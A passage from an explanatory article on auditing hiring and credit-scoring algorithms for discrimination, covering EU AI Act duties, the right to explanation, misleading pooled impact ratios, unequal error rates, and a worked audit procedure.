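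The explanations may also be inaccurate, because a model's owner can make them look innocuous while the model's decisions still disadvantage a group. Auditors should therefore measure the system's actual decisions about real applicants, and choose the records themselves instead of accepting a sample from the owner.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and for scoring people's creditworthiness. Providers must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. They must also design the system so that people can oversee it, interpret its output and resist the tendency to trust it automatically. The Act doesn't specify a fairness criterion or require SHAP, LIME or any other explanation method.

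These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026), an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems that the Act lists by use, such as those for hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The AI Act also includes a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. EU data protection law already contains a related right. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer on the basis of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that people can obtain an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula isn't enough. It suggested that a company could tell the person how far a change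 in the data would have changed the result. A company can find this out by running the model again with different data, whereas a SHAP value for income may not show whether a different income would have changed the result.

The table matches the main legal questions with the evidence that can answer them.

| Question | Main evidence | Use of attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Does a New York City audit contain the required figures? | Selection rates and impact ratios | None |
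| Why did this lender refuse this applicant? | The deployed model and the applicant's data | To rank the reasons |
| Does a practice put a group at a disadvantage? | Decisions compared by group | To look for the cause |
| Would changing one input have changed this decision? | A new run of the same model | To suggest which input to change |
| Was a less discriminatory alternative available? | Accuracy and disparity of other models | To suggest alternatives |

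### Passing a pooled audit and failing job by job

Group comparisons can also mislead, especially when an auditor combines decisions about different jobs. For example, the pooled selection rates can be equal even when each job has an impact ratio well below four-fifths.

| | Group a selected | Group b selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance job | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 for group b |
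| Warehouse job | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 for group a |
| Both jobs pooled | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1 |

Pooling can also create a disparity that doesn't exist within any single job. Suppose the warehouse selects 80 percent of applicants from each group and the finance firm selects 20 percent. If three-quarters of group a apply to the warehouse and three-quarters of group b apply to the finance firm, the pooled selection rates are 65 percent for group a and 35 percent for group b, a ratio of 0.54.

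Bommasani and colleagues found that the first problem occurs in practice. They obtained data on about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, had screened every application by scoring how the applicant played a set of online games. The pooled selection rate was 58.3 percent for White applicants, 53.3 percent for Asian applicants and 52.5 percent for Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants, the lowest of the three groups, was 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold.

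The researchers then separately tested each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Because they were testing hundreds of positions, they also applied a correction designed to keep false alarms to about 5 percent of flagged positions.

| | Asian applicants | Black applicants |
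|---|---|---|
| Positions with adverse impact | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% |
| Extra recommendations if the group had matched the most selected group there | 29,320 | 11,513 |

Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, compared the pattern in Dunham's article to a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Opposite effects cancelling out may explain part of the result, but only 0.5 percent of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. The main reason is probably that a minority of very unequal positions were averaged with many that were closer to equal.

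The vendor tried to debias each model before use. In a study funded by the vendor, outside researchers found that the seven models they inspected were trained with constraints against adverse impact. Such constraints don't guarantee equal rates among later applicants for a particular job, who may differ from the people in the vendor's data.

The study covers one vendor and one unusual kind of test, and about 60 percent of applicants hadn't reported their race. It doesn't establish that any employer broke the law, because the researchers couldn't tell how well the scores predicted performance or whether a less discriminatory model was available. The finding still shows a weakness in New York City's audits. The city's guidance lets a vendor give an auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all the data. Bommasani and colleagues recommend calculating the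 ratios separately for each position.

The study also found that 10 percent of the applicants who applied to four positions received no recommendation for any of them. The figure would have been about 3 percent if rejections had been independent across positions and each position had rejected 41.8 percent of applicants, the average in the data. The vendor's models reuse an applicant's game results for 330 days, so someone who does badly with one employer is likely to do badly with the next. Impact ratios don't measure this repeated rejection, even when calculated separately for every job. It can happen to people in every group at the same rate, in which case all the ratios would be 1.

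### When unequal error rates don't show a worse model

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually have different error rates for groups whose circumstances differ, which makes comparisons of error rates hard to interpret.

Suppose applicants with strong finances repay 80 percent of the time and those with weak finances 40 percent, in both groups. A lender approves only those with strong finances. Half of group a have strong finances, compared with a fifth of group b. Among people who would repay, the lender approves

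- group a: (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 67 percent
- group b: (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.4) = 33 percent

The true positive rates differ widely even though the lender estimates everyone's chance of repayment correctly. Collecting more data on group b wouldn't close the gap.

Pfohl and colleagues propose a second comparison alongside the ordinary one. The auditor reweights the whole population to match group b's mix of a chosen characteristic, then subtracts the reweighted population's result from group b's actual result. In the lending example, a population in which one-fifth have strong finances has a true positive rate of 33 percent, the same as group b's, so the mix of finances accounts for the whole gap. In US census data, differences in the inputs explained more of the performance gaps between racial and ethnic groups for models predicting income than for models predicting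 enrolment in public health insurance.

A difference of zero doesn't clear the lender. If its model ignores group membership and finances are the only relevant input, the second comparison gives zero no matter how badly the model predicts, as Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge. The method also takes the mix of finances as given, although past discrimination may be why fewer people in group b have strong finances. Both comparisons can fail if the records are a biased sample, for example because a lender learns only whether the people it approved repaid their loans.

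An auditor should therefore report both the ordinary and the reweighted comparison. The ordinary one shows how many creditworthy people in each group the lender refuses, which matters to those people whatever the cause. The reweighted one helps to show whether a more accurate model could refuse fewer of them.

### A working order for an audit

The order of the tests matters because attributions are easier to interpret once the auditor has found a gap and measured it. Suppose an auditor examines a tool that screens applicants for one warehouse job and uses sex as an input.

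An auditor should first measure the disparity and report a confidence interval. The tool selected 100 of 200 men and 70 of 200 women, an impact ratio of 0.70 with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.88, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The auditor should also report how many applicants didn't state their sex and, if reliable outcome data exist, the error rates for each group.

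The auditor then reruns the tool on all 400 applications, changing only the entry for sex. Three decisions change, so direct use of that entry can explain very little of the gap of 30 women. The test doesn't rule out the use of proxies for sex.

Attributions can help an auditor look for the cause of a gap in selection rates. The auditor explains the decisions, coded as 1 or 0, with interventional SHAP and averages the attributions separately for men and women. The input that contributes most to the gap is the number of months since an applicant's last job. To follow up this lead, the auditor reruns the women's applications with that input set to zero, and the tool selects 18 more of them. That would raise the women's selection rate to 44 percent and the impact ratio to 0.88. The employer now has to answer whether time out of work predicts how well people do this job.

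**Any remedy should be verified on external data.** Suppose the vendor's debiased version has a ratio of 0.95 on the first warehouse's records, and the employer wants to use it at a second warehouse, where the groups may differ in other ways. A trial there selects 60 of 150 men and 45 of 150 women. The ratio is 0.75, but the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.03, so the trial neither confirms a disparity nor rules one out. The employer would have to keep recording decisions by group until it had enough applicants to tell.
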